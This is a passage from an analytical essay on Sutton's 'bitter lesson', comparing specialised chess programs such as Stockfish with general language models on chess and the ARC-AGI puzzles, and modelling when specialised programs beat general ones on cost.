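| Part of Stockfish | Specialised for | Chess knowledge that people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Search rules | Two-player games, with adjustments for chess | Exceptions for checks, captures and some endgames |
| Network inputs | Chess | Which relations between pieces to include |
| Network weights | Chess | None directly, though the first networks learned from a hand-written evaluation |
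| Integer arithmetic | Ordinary processors | None |
| Tests of each change | Chess | None, since the results of games decide |

Stockfish's network does a tiny fraction of the work per position that Leela's does, yet Stockfish has won every season final between them since 2020 on much less electricity. This refutes the idea that the larger learned model must win, and so the "scale is all you need" reading of the lesson. Stockfish also shows that specialisation can help on a fixed machine. Nasu's design is fast because a move changes only a few inputs and because the network uses only arithmetic that an ordinary processor does quickly. Neither feature adds any knowledge of how to play well.

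Stockfish mostly confirms what Sutton wrote about domain knowledge. People no longer hand-code values for features such as passed pawns and open files, and the program plays far better without them. But the first networks learned from a program full of hand-written knowledge.

The choice of inputs does not clearly support either side. Pairing every piece with the king reflects players' knowledge that a piece's value depends on where the kings stand. Version 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed some of the threat inputs as redundant. Version 18 gained up to 46 points over the version before it, and version 19 gained up to 44, but both included other changes, so the gain from the inputs alone is unknown.

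Sutton would expect hand-chosen inputs to become unnecessary as networks grow. Leela's large transformer can work out from the board which pieces attack each other, using billions of operations per position. Stockfish's network, in its original form, uses only about 18,500 operations per position, most of them in layers with 32 outputs, so it has little capacity to discover threats itself. The fewer operations a network can use per position, the more it can gain from people choosing good inputs.

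This is close to Hsu's 1991 proposal that people choose the features and set the weights statistically. Stockfish's developers can set the weights using hundreds of billions of positions, which no one in 1991 had the computing resources to produce.

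## General-purpose models on narrow tasks: language models at chess and the ARC puzzles

Leela and Stockfish can only play chess. A large language model can also write letters, fix software and answer questions about history, and it learned its chess mostly from the articles, books and game records in its training text. It uses far more computation than either program to choose a move.

### Finishing a game

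In 2025 many language models could not finish a game of chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models. Before each move, a model could request the current board or a list of the legal moves, but it had no record of earlier moves. It lost if it made no move in ten exchanges, or if it failed three times in one exchange to give a valid instruction.

Each model first played 30 games against an opponent that picked its moves at random. Fifteen reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, won 45% of their games on average. Another 29 models not trained to do this won fewer than 1% of their games and lost 72% by failing to follow the instructions. Only OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, won all 30 games.

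Kolasani and colleagues then matched some of the best models against Dragon 1, a chess program with adjustable strength. At low effort, o3 earned a rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the average player.

Some failures came from the format of the answer rather than the chess. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that when o3 had no list of legal moves, the testers' software could not read 51% of its answers, while only 1.6% were illegal moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports malformed moves in 14.4% of the answers from Claude Opus, but in 0.07% of those from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning.

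*ChessArena* also trained a small language model on chess. Its answers, by contrast, were readable, but 30.7% of its moves were illegal. When the model was given a list of legal moves, the figure fell to 0.2%. Ordinary code can produce that list in microseconds, so a tiny specialised program removed nearly all of the general model's illegal moves.

### What a move costs

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested newer models at high reasoning effort. Each model played four games against each of eight chess programs, and the researchers converted the results to the Lichess rating scale, on which the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730. The table lists three general models alongside the versions of Stockfish used as opponents.

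| Player | Positions searched per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 1822 |
| Stockfish | 10 | 1978 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 2071 |
| Stockfish | 100 | 2085 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 2201 |
| Stockfish | 1,000 | 2597 |
| Stockfish | 3,000 | 2838 |

For 32 games, Kolasani and colleagues' formula for rating uncertainty gives a standard error of about 90 points, so the test does not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. The scale is also generous. Braun's matches put Stockfish 13 at around 1,700 when it searched 1,000 positions. Still, the best of these models play decent chess, which few people would have said of o3.

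Bhaskar and colleagues did not play more games with GPT-5.6 Sol because a game often cost more than $15. That is nearly 40 cents a move in a 40-move game.

On a phone that searches 200,000 positions a second, Stockfish needs 0.2 seconds for all 40 moves at 1,000 positions a move. The $15 price covers OpenAI's hardware and profit, so a fair comparison should include the cost of the phone. If the phone costs $500 and lasts three years, 0.2 seconds of its life costs about a millionth of a dollar, and the electricity adds almost nothing. Stockfish on the phone therefore plays about 500 points better for less than a ten-millionth of the money.

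No plausible error in these assumptions would close this gap. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, but even a model that played as well as Stockfish would have to become millions of times cheaper to run before it made sense to use it for chess.

### Attaching a chess network to a language model

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a model that can explain its chess moves, by connecting a Leela network with 240 million parameters to a general language model with 3 billion. The connection lets the language model use Leela's internal representation of the board.

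QUEEN first learned to answer simple questions about positions, such as which pieces attack a square. It then learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and after that it trained in rounds. For each training position, QUEEN explained the positions that followed from three promising moves. Another language model merged the three explanations into one for the original position, and Stockfish removed those that recommended worse moves than before. QUEEN then trained on the rest. This is AlphaZero's method of learning from its own search, carried out in English. After seven rounds its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697.

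QUEEN's chess ability came from the Leela network. When the researchers replaced Leela with a written list of where the pieces stood, the model's rating after the first stage was 514, the rating for a player that loses all 32 games. QUEEN also plays worse than Leela alone, so adding the language model provides explanations but weakens the play.

One side experiment repeats, on a small scale, the pattern Sutton describes. The researchers started a second copy of the model on explanations built from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation function, rather than on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations.

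| Rating after | Start from GPT-5.6 Sol | Start from hand-written chess rules | Lead of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1782 | 2115 | 333 |
| Round 2 | 2024 | 2432 | 408 |
| Round 3 | 2187 | 2476 | 289 |
| Round 4 | 2346 | 2497 | 151 |

Human knowledge gave a large early lead, which shrank as both copies kept training. Each rating is based on so few games that any one row could be off by a hundred points or more, and four rounds are too few to tell whether the lead would have vanished.

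### Writing the program instead of playing

Most chess tests of language models don't let them run a chess program. In Kaggle's 2025 contest, the models had only text, with no tools and no checking of moves, according to Chessdom. (Kaggle is Google's platform for data-science competitions.) Such rules make sense for measuring how well a model reasons. The results are much less useful for judging how well it could help someone who wants good moves, since a model with a computer could download Stockfish or write its own chess program.

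The best evidence that models can write such programs comes from other games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the model could run code, it wrote its own tools for each game, including software to read the board, a model of the rules, search algorithms and planners. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw.

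Writing a chess program should be easier than writing one to solve ARC puzzles, because the rules are known and programmers have published their methods for 70 years. Even a program no stronger than Belle would probably beat the language model that wrote it. Belle earned a master's rating by searching 160,000 positions a second with a simple evaluation, and a phone can match that speed.

If GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, spent $150 writing and testing a specialised chess program, that would equal the cost of playing ten games directly at $15 each. Every later game would then be nearly free.

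Both sides of the argument about the bitter lesson could cite a chess program written by a language model as support. Nobody would have had to specialise by hand, as Sutton would hope. But the phone would still run an ordinary chess program, as Breunig would expect, and its methods would come from the many programmers whose work the model was trained on.

### The ARC puzzles and o3's bill

Chess researchers seldom report the price of a move, but the ARC Prize foundation publishes the cost per puzzle alongside the score for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The rule is different in every puzzle, so nobody can write one program for all of them, whereas Stockfish can play any game of chess.

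Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on private puzzles from the original ARC set, ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Computers did badly for years, and the best eligible entry in the 2024 contest, which ran on a small fixed budget, scored 53.5%.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the ARC puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Gaining those 12 percentage points took a hundredfold increase in cost.

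ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its lowest effort, scored 88.0% for 67 cents a puzzle. The price had fallen by a factor of about 30,000 in a year and a half, compared with the five- to tenfold a year that Neil Thompson and his colleagues measured across AI benchmarks. Some of the fall came from making fewer attempts at each puzzle, so the price of computation fell much less than the price of the score.

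### Models with a few million parameters

In mid-2025 it looked as if very small specialised models might rival large ones at lower cost. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the company Sapient Intelligence, had 27 million parameters, about as many as AlphaZero. It was trained without internet text on about a thousand puzzles, which its developers multiplied by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. It is called hierarchical because it links two networks, one slow and one fast. It also fed its answer back through itself several times to improve it. Its developers reported a score of about 40% on public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

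ARC Prize published its check of HRM that August as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on puzzles that had never been public and 2% on the harder second set, ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size did about as well, so the two-speed design had contributed little. Repeatedly refining the answer and training on altered copies of the puzzles mattered much more.

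HRM was small, but it cost about $1.50 a puzzle because it had to train on the examples in the new puzzles before it could solve them. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5 Mini, which scored 54.3% at 12 cents a puzzle, according to The Decoder.

Later small models did better. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model kept the refinement but dropped the hierarchy, and it had only about 7 million parameters. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize gave the paper describing it first place in its 2025 awards.

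The cheapest result is from Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. He trains a transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It trains on the example pairs from all the puzzles at once, including the ones it will have to solve, with the test answers hidden, and it learns a separate set of numbers to represent each puzzle's rule. The whole run costs 67 cents, which is less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public test puzzles, but solving a single new puzzle would still require paying for most of the run.

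The next table lists scores and costs for larger systems. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, ran offline on limited hardware after its team had trained it on a very large number of artificial puzzles.

| Test | System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, larger budget | December 2024 | 88% | $20,000 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
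| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5 Mini | August 2025 | 54.3% | $0.12 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | Mid-2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5 Mini | August 2025 | 4.4% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grok 4 | Mid-2025 | About 16% | $2–4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | Late 2025 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | Mid-2026 | 62.2% | $1.68 |

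At 20 cents a puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, the specialised NVARC scored more than five times as high as GPT-5 Mini, and it beat Grok 4 at a tenth of the price or less. NVARC was scored in a contest that used different hidden puzzles from those used for commercial models, but that can hardly explain so wide a gap. A month later, a general model could score much higher than NVARC for two dollars a puzzle. That was cheaper than a person, since ARC Prize had paid its human testers $5 a puzzle plus a fee for turning up, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out.

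### A general model on the contest's budget

By November 2026 the large general models could solve almost all of the puzzles in the first two ARC sets. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, with Google's and Anthropic's best models within two or three points of it.

The 2026 contest is better evidence about small budgets, because entries again had to run offline on modest hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

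*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general language model with 176 billion parameters that anyone can download. Frieder had four L4 graphics cards for twelve hours. At a dollar per card per hour, the run would cost $48, or tens of cents per puzzle.

A model of that size does not normally fit on the four cards, which hold 96 gigabytes in total, because its parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The model consists largely of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process any given word. Frieder removed some of the experts and stored the remaining parameters at three bits each, which would shrink even the full model to about 66 gigabytes. He then trained the compressed model to imitate the original.

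Several copies of the model then work separately on each puzzle. Each writes and tests a program that turns the first grid into the second, and another copy inspects and corrects the results. So the general model writes a small specialised program for every puzzle, much as GPT-6 Astra did for every game.

This took a great deal of human effort, and Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score. Most of the effort went into fitting a large model onto small GPUs and running it faster, and little went into knowledge of the puzzles. According to ARC Prize, a team that ran a smaller general model in the ARC-AGI-3 contest reported that handmade tools hurt its results, and that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images.

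Small models trained from scratch have improved too. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026, a score that would have won the previous year's contest. It was still more than 50 percentage points behind Frieder's compressed general model.

So the small models' advantage per dollar holds only at low scores. If about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is enough, and there are hundreds of puzzles to solve at once, Vakde's transformer costs roughly a seventieth as much per puzzle as GPT-5 Mini did. That transformer was tested on public puzzles, though, and HRM did worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones. None of the small models has come near 88% at any price. On ARC-AGI-2, the specialised entries led at around 20 cents a puzzle in late 2025, but within about a year a general model had beaten the winning score on a similar budget.

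New abilities are still expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3, which scored 99.9%, cost almost $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished, so the same money would have bought more than a thousand human attempts. Less reasoning per move did not always make a run cheaper. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, the model scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort, and 35.2% for about $50,000 with no reasoning. It seems to have needed many more steps without reasoning.

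### How far chess stands for other tasks

Chess has exact rules and clear results, so programs can generate their own data and be compared by playing each other. The rules also stay the same, so a few decades of work on one program can be used in billions of games.

Like chess, the ARC puzzles have clear answers, but each rule comes with only a handful of examples, and no second puzzle uses the same rule, so a solver can't reuse what it learned about it. A specialised program is therefore worth writing only if it takes almost no effort, which is why the approach took off once language models could write one for each puzzle. The model can check its program against the examples, much as a chess program can be tested in games.

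Much paid work has no such check. ARC Prize warns that even ARC-AGI-3 has fixed mechanics and goals, unlike the real world. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees, although GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 had each scored above 93% on ARC-AGI-2 the same month.

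## What decides the winner on a given budget

A program with more chess knowledge can search less and still play as well. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, studied this trade-off in chess endings, which are simple enough for a programmer to try relying entirely on knowledge or entirely on search.

### The cheapest way to play an ending

Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* builds on Michie's work and compares four programs for the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Ken Thompson, who built Belle, made a table of the kind in the first row.

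| Program | What it stores | What it does for each move |
|---|---|---|
| Table | The best move for each of about 4 million positions | Looks up one entry |
| Rules for moves | Classes of positions, each with a move | Works out which class the position belongs to |
| Rules for stages | Stages of the ending, each with a goal | Searches as far as the next goal |
| Full search | The rules of chess | Searches to the end of the game |

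Dividing the ending into stages greatly reduces the search. If every position had ten moves and the win took 12 plies, a full search would follow a trillion lines, while four searches of three plies each would follow 4,000 in all. But an expert must supply the goal for each stage.

Van Emden and Vellino plot each program by the memory and processor cycles it needs. A programmer can speed up the full search by storing results, or shrink the table by compressing it, but each further step helps less. On logarithmic axes, the most efficient programs therefore lie on a curve that bends towards the origin. The computers on sale at a given price, some faster and some with more memory, lie on a curve that bends the other way. At a very low price the curves do not meet, and no computer at that price can play the ending. As the price rises, the curves first touch near the two programs that use rules,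 so the cheapest solution lies between the full search and the table.

This argument assumes that buyers can find computers as small and slow as they like. Van Emden and Vellino admit in a footnote that even the cheapest computers on sale can run efficient programs for every chess ending in the literature. If the cheapest computer can do the job, a more efficient program saves money only when the job has to be done a great many times.

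The memory axis also mixes two kinds of knowledge. An expert writes the goals for the stages, but a computer produces the table by searching, and no one has to understand why its moves are good. Michie disliked such tables because an entry gives a move but not its purpose.

### How much search a piece of knowledge replaces

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, applied the trade-off to whole games. Perfect knowledge of a game would make search unnecessary, and a complete search would make rules of thumb unnecessary. Neither is feasible in an interesting game, so every program needs some of each. They drew a revised graph of the trade-off and supported it with experiments in chess, Othello and draughts (checkers), using a new measure, the "noisy oracle". An oracle gives the true value of every position, but a noisy one is sometimes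 wrong, as any real evaluation function is.

Draughts programs came closest to perfect knowledge. Schaeffer's program Chinook stored the result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, 444 billion in all, and its search sometimes reached one of these positions from the first move of a game. Chinook therefore depended less on its evaluation function than a chess program does.

Chess seemed not to fit the graph because earlier experiments had suggested that strength rose linearly with search depth. Junghanns and Schaeffer called those results misleading and attributed them to properties of chess and of chess programs, such as the frequent errors that Junghanns and colleagues blamed in a companion study.

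The shape of that line determines how much computation a piece of knowledge can replace. Suppose a rule adds 100 rating points and each ply takes six times as much computation as the last. If every ply added 200 points, the rule would always be worth half a ply, or about 2.4 times as much computation. But in Ernst Heinz's games with Fritz 6, the seventh ply added 169 points and the twelfth only 84. At those rates, the rule would be worth about three times as much computation at seven plies and eight times as much at twelve.

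Knowledge would then matter more to a program with a fast computer, which is the opposite of what most people take from Sutton. But the calculation assumes that the rule adds 100 points at every depth, and a deep search already finds much of what a rule could supply. Guid and Bratko also found that the returns from deeper search depend on the value of the position and, to some extent, on the phase of the game, so the amount of search a rule is worth can change from one move to the next.

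To make a program stronger, knowledge that halves its speed has to add more points than doubling the search would. By Laskos's formula for Houdini 3, doubling the search adds 18,100 / (ln N)² points for a program searching N positions per move. Setting this equal to the points the knowledge adds and solving for N gives the budget above which the knowledge makes the program stronger.

| Points gained when both versions search the same number of positions | Positions per move at which the knowledge breaks even |
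|---|---|
| 300 | 2,400 |
| 170 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 700,000 |

The middle row is roughly what Stockfish's first neural network added in 2020. By this estimate, the network would have weakened the program below about 30,000 positions per move. A modern processor can search that many in a few hundredths of a second, but Stockfish 8 on a 386 would have taken half a minute. The threshold would be lower if the network helps a shallow search more than a deep one, which seems likely. Even so, a slow evaluation can strengthen a program on a fast machine and weaken it on a slow one, whether its knowledge came from people or from training.

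### Comparing programs at every budget

A match shows which program is stronger at only one budget. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) proposes comparing systems at every budget. He defines a system's grasp of a task as the performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed allowance of outside information. The allowance matters because information can replace work. For example, a chess program that is told the best move doesn't need to search. An opening book is part of the program, but a hint about the current position comes from outside.

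One system dominates another if it can reach, with no more work, every level of performance the other reaches. If system A needs less work to reach a low level but system B needs less to reach a high one, neither dominates. Their curves of performance against work cross, and which system is better depends on the budget or the target.

On the ARC puzzles, the best method depends on the budget. Vakde's small transformer is by far the cheapest way to score 44% on ARC-AGI-1, but only large general models have reached 88%. At chess, by contrast, Stockfish plays better than any of the language models in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests while using a tiny fraction of their computation. Leela loses more strength than Stockfish 8 on slow processors, so it might overtake Stockfish at some very large budget, but its tournament results barely improved when both programs got much faster machines.

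In one of Sunehag's examples, a program has to find a single 20-bit string by testing candidates one at a time, which takes up to about a million tests. Each bit it is given halves that maximum, so five bits reduce it to 32,768. A program without those five bits needs a computer 32 times as fast to keep up. If the price of computing power halves every two years, that computer will cost as much in ten years as the slower one does now. Until then, anyone on a fixed budget is better off with the five bits.

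Other knowledge saves more computation as the problem grows. Sunehag describes a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it matches. Simulating 1,024 steps to find one cell's value takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the value depends only on the starting values of that cell and the cell that many places to its right. For 1,024 steps, a short program can scan along the row and compare the two in about a thousand operations. When the number of steps doubles, the simulation takes about four times as long and the short program about twice as long.

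An endgame table, by contrast, helps only in the positions it covers. Alpha-beta pruning is like the short program, because the factor it saves grows with every additional ply. Sutton's warning applies best to knowledge that helps no more on a faster machine than on a slow one, such as a bonus for rooks on open files.

Sunehag counts the work of acquiring a capability separately from the work of using it. For example, building an endgame table is a separate task from consulting it. A buyer pays for both, directly or indirectly, so comparing only running costs is incomplete.

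### A break-even model

Suppose two methods give answers of the same quality. The specialised method costs F to build and s per use. The general method already exists and costs G per use, which is more than s. Computation gets cheaper at a rate of g a year, so after t years both running costs have shrunk by a factor of e^(−gt). F pays mostly for people's time and stays the same. For someone who needs N uses, the two bills are

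general: N × G × e^(−gt)

specialised: F + N × s × e^(−gt)

They are equal when

t = ln((G − s) × N / F) / g.

If t is negative, the general method is cheaper already.

The table illustrates the formula with made-up figures. G is one dollar, s is a tenth of a cent, and prices halve every two years, which makes g about 0.35. The last column lowers F from $100,000 to $150, assuming an AI system could write the program for that much. Ten games of chess against GPT-5.6 Sol cost roughly the same amount.

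| Uses | General method today | Specialised method today (F = $100,000) | General method becomes cheaper (F = $100,000) | General method becomes cheaper (F = $150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $100,001 | At once | After 5.5 years |
| 1 million | $1 million | $101,000 | After 6.6 years | After 25 years |
| 1 billion | $1 billion | $1.1 million | After 27 years | After 45 years |

After 27 years, one use of the general method would cost about a hundredth of a cent, and a billion uses would cost about as much as building the specialised program.

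If prices stopped falling, g would be zero and neither bill would change. With the larger F, the general method would stay cheaper for anyone with fewer than about 100,000 uses, and the specialised method would stay cheaper for everyone else.

Cheap AI programmers make the specialised method attractive for much smaller jobs, as the last column shows. If an AI system does all the work of building the program, F is mostly the cost of computation, so it also falls at the rate g. Every term in both methods' costs then shrinks by the same factor, t cancels out, and whichever method is cheaper today stays cheaper. In this model, falling prices favour the general method only because human work does not get cheaper as computation does.

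Most programs are used over many years. If a specialised program built today serves n uses a year indefinitely, it saves n × (G − s) / g in total. With prices halving every two years, 1/g is 2.9 years, so the total can never exceed 2.9 years of savings at today's prices. If F is $100,000, the program is worth building at about 35,000 uses a year or more. At constant prices the yearly savings would never shrink, and even a thousand uses a year would repay the cost after a century.

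The model also assumes that the specialised program has not been built yet. Someone who already owns one has no reason to drop it while s is below G, unless maintaining it costs too much.

Equal quality is the hardest assumption to meet. Sunehag calculates how many attempts a system needs for a 90% chance of at least one success. It needs 22 if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and five if each has a 40% chance. For an unreliable general method, G has to cover all the attempts and the work of checking which one succeeded, even though each attempt may be cheap.

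### Whether computation is still getting cheaper

The assumption that the price of computation halves every two years is slightly cautious for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar grows 49% a year, which implies a halving about every 21 months. *The Price of Progress*, by Neil Thompson and co-authors, found that the price of an answer has fallen much faster, by a factor of five to ten a year. The next table puts these rates into the model, with F at $100,000.

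| Trend | Price halves every | Wait for a million uses | Wait for a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, slow end of Epoch AI's range | 27 months | 7.5 years | 30 years |
| AI chips, central estimate | 21 months | 5.8 years | 23 years |
| AI chips, fast end of the range | 16 months | 4.5 years | 18 years |
| Same AI performance, fivefold a year | 5 months | 1.4 years | 5.7 years |
| Same AI performance, tenfold a year | 4 months | 1 year | 4 years |

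At the rates in the last two rows, a specialised program that will be used a million times is hardly worth starting if it takes a year to build. But those rates come from recent AI benchmarks, and nobody knows whether they will last another five years. Stockfish also has a large lead. A game costs ten million times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol as with Stockfish on a phone, and closing that gap would take about seven years even if prices fell tenfold a year, or 46 years if they halved every two years.

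The price of a single chip has gone up, even though each operation costs less. A buyer with a small job therefore has to rent a share of a chip, rather than buy one, to benefit from the lower cost per operation. Epoch AI's figures also cover AI chips, not the ordinary processors that run Stockfish.

In 2022, Thompson and colleagues worried that this kind of progress was ending. In their data, the computing power of leading chess programs grew 38% a year, and ratings rose by about 38 points a year. If the price of computing stayed constant, the bill for keeping up that growth would rise 25-fold in a decade. If performance per dollar grew 49% a year, the bill would instead fall by about 7% a year. Trends in AI chips have not confirmed the worry so far.

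Energy costs could still stop the price from falling. Econlib lists them, along with data shortages, among the reasons AI developers cannot simply keep scaling. In the break-even model, a cost that never falls sets a minimum for G. If ten cents of the one-dollar price were electricity that never got cheaper, a million uses would always cost at least $100,000, and the general method would never overtake the specialised one. For a billion uses, a minimum of a hundredth of a cent per use would have the same effect. More efficient chips lower the minimum because they use less electricity for the same work.

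### Does the lesson reverse when computation is dear?

The case for a reversal rests on the finding by Thompson and colleagues that steady gains take exponentially more computation. By their estimate, gaining 73 rating points takes twice the computing power, which doubles the bill if prices are flat. A programmer who finds a rule worth 73 points pays for it once and can copy it for nothing. The rule saves $500 a year for someone who spends $1,000 a year on computation, and $500,000 for someone who spends a million. So if prices stay flat, hiring another programmer is a better use of money than buying another machine once the bill is large enough. Thompson and colleagues similarly expect further improvements to become "economically unappetizing" in many fields as hardware stops getting cheaper.

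How soon a buyer reaches that size depends on what the answers are worth. Thompson and colleagues found that in oil exploration, ten times as much computing power went with a rise of 43 percentage points in BP's drilling success rate. An onshore well costs roughly $5 million to $8 million. If a company's success rate rose from 30% to 73%, it would drill about two fewer wells for each one that struck oil, saving some $10 million each time. Such a company should keep buying computation long after a chess programmer has stopped.

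The argument also isn't specific to human knowledge. A better search algorithm worth 73 points would save exactly as much as a rule about chess, and so would a trained evaluation function once somebody had paid for the training. Econlib's article calls for "efficiency and algorithmic cleverness", and Brent Buckner commented below it that better learning algorithms do not refute the bitter lesson, which is also Sutton's view.

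Sutton's best defence is that his argument is about growing computation, so no contest on a fixed budget can refute it. He granted that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. Refuting him would require a long period in which computation kept growing and the knowledge-based program stayed ahead.

This defence is sound, but it leaves open how long the short term lasts. In the break-even model, it lasts 6.6 years for a million uses and 27 years for a billion, and it never ends if the cost of building falls as fast as the cost of running. A firm that needs a program for a million uses now and expects to replace it within five years should build the specialised one, even if the general methods Sutton favours would win by year seven.
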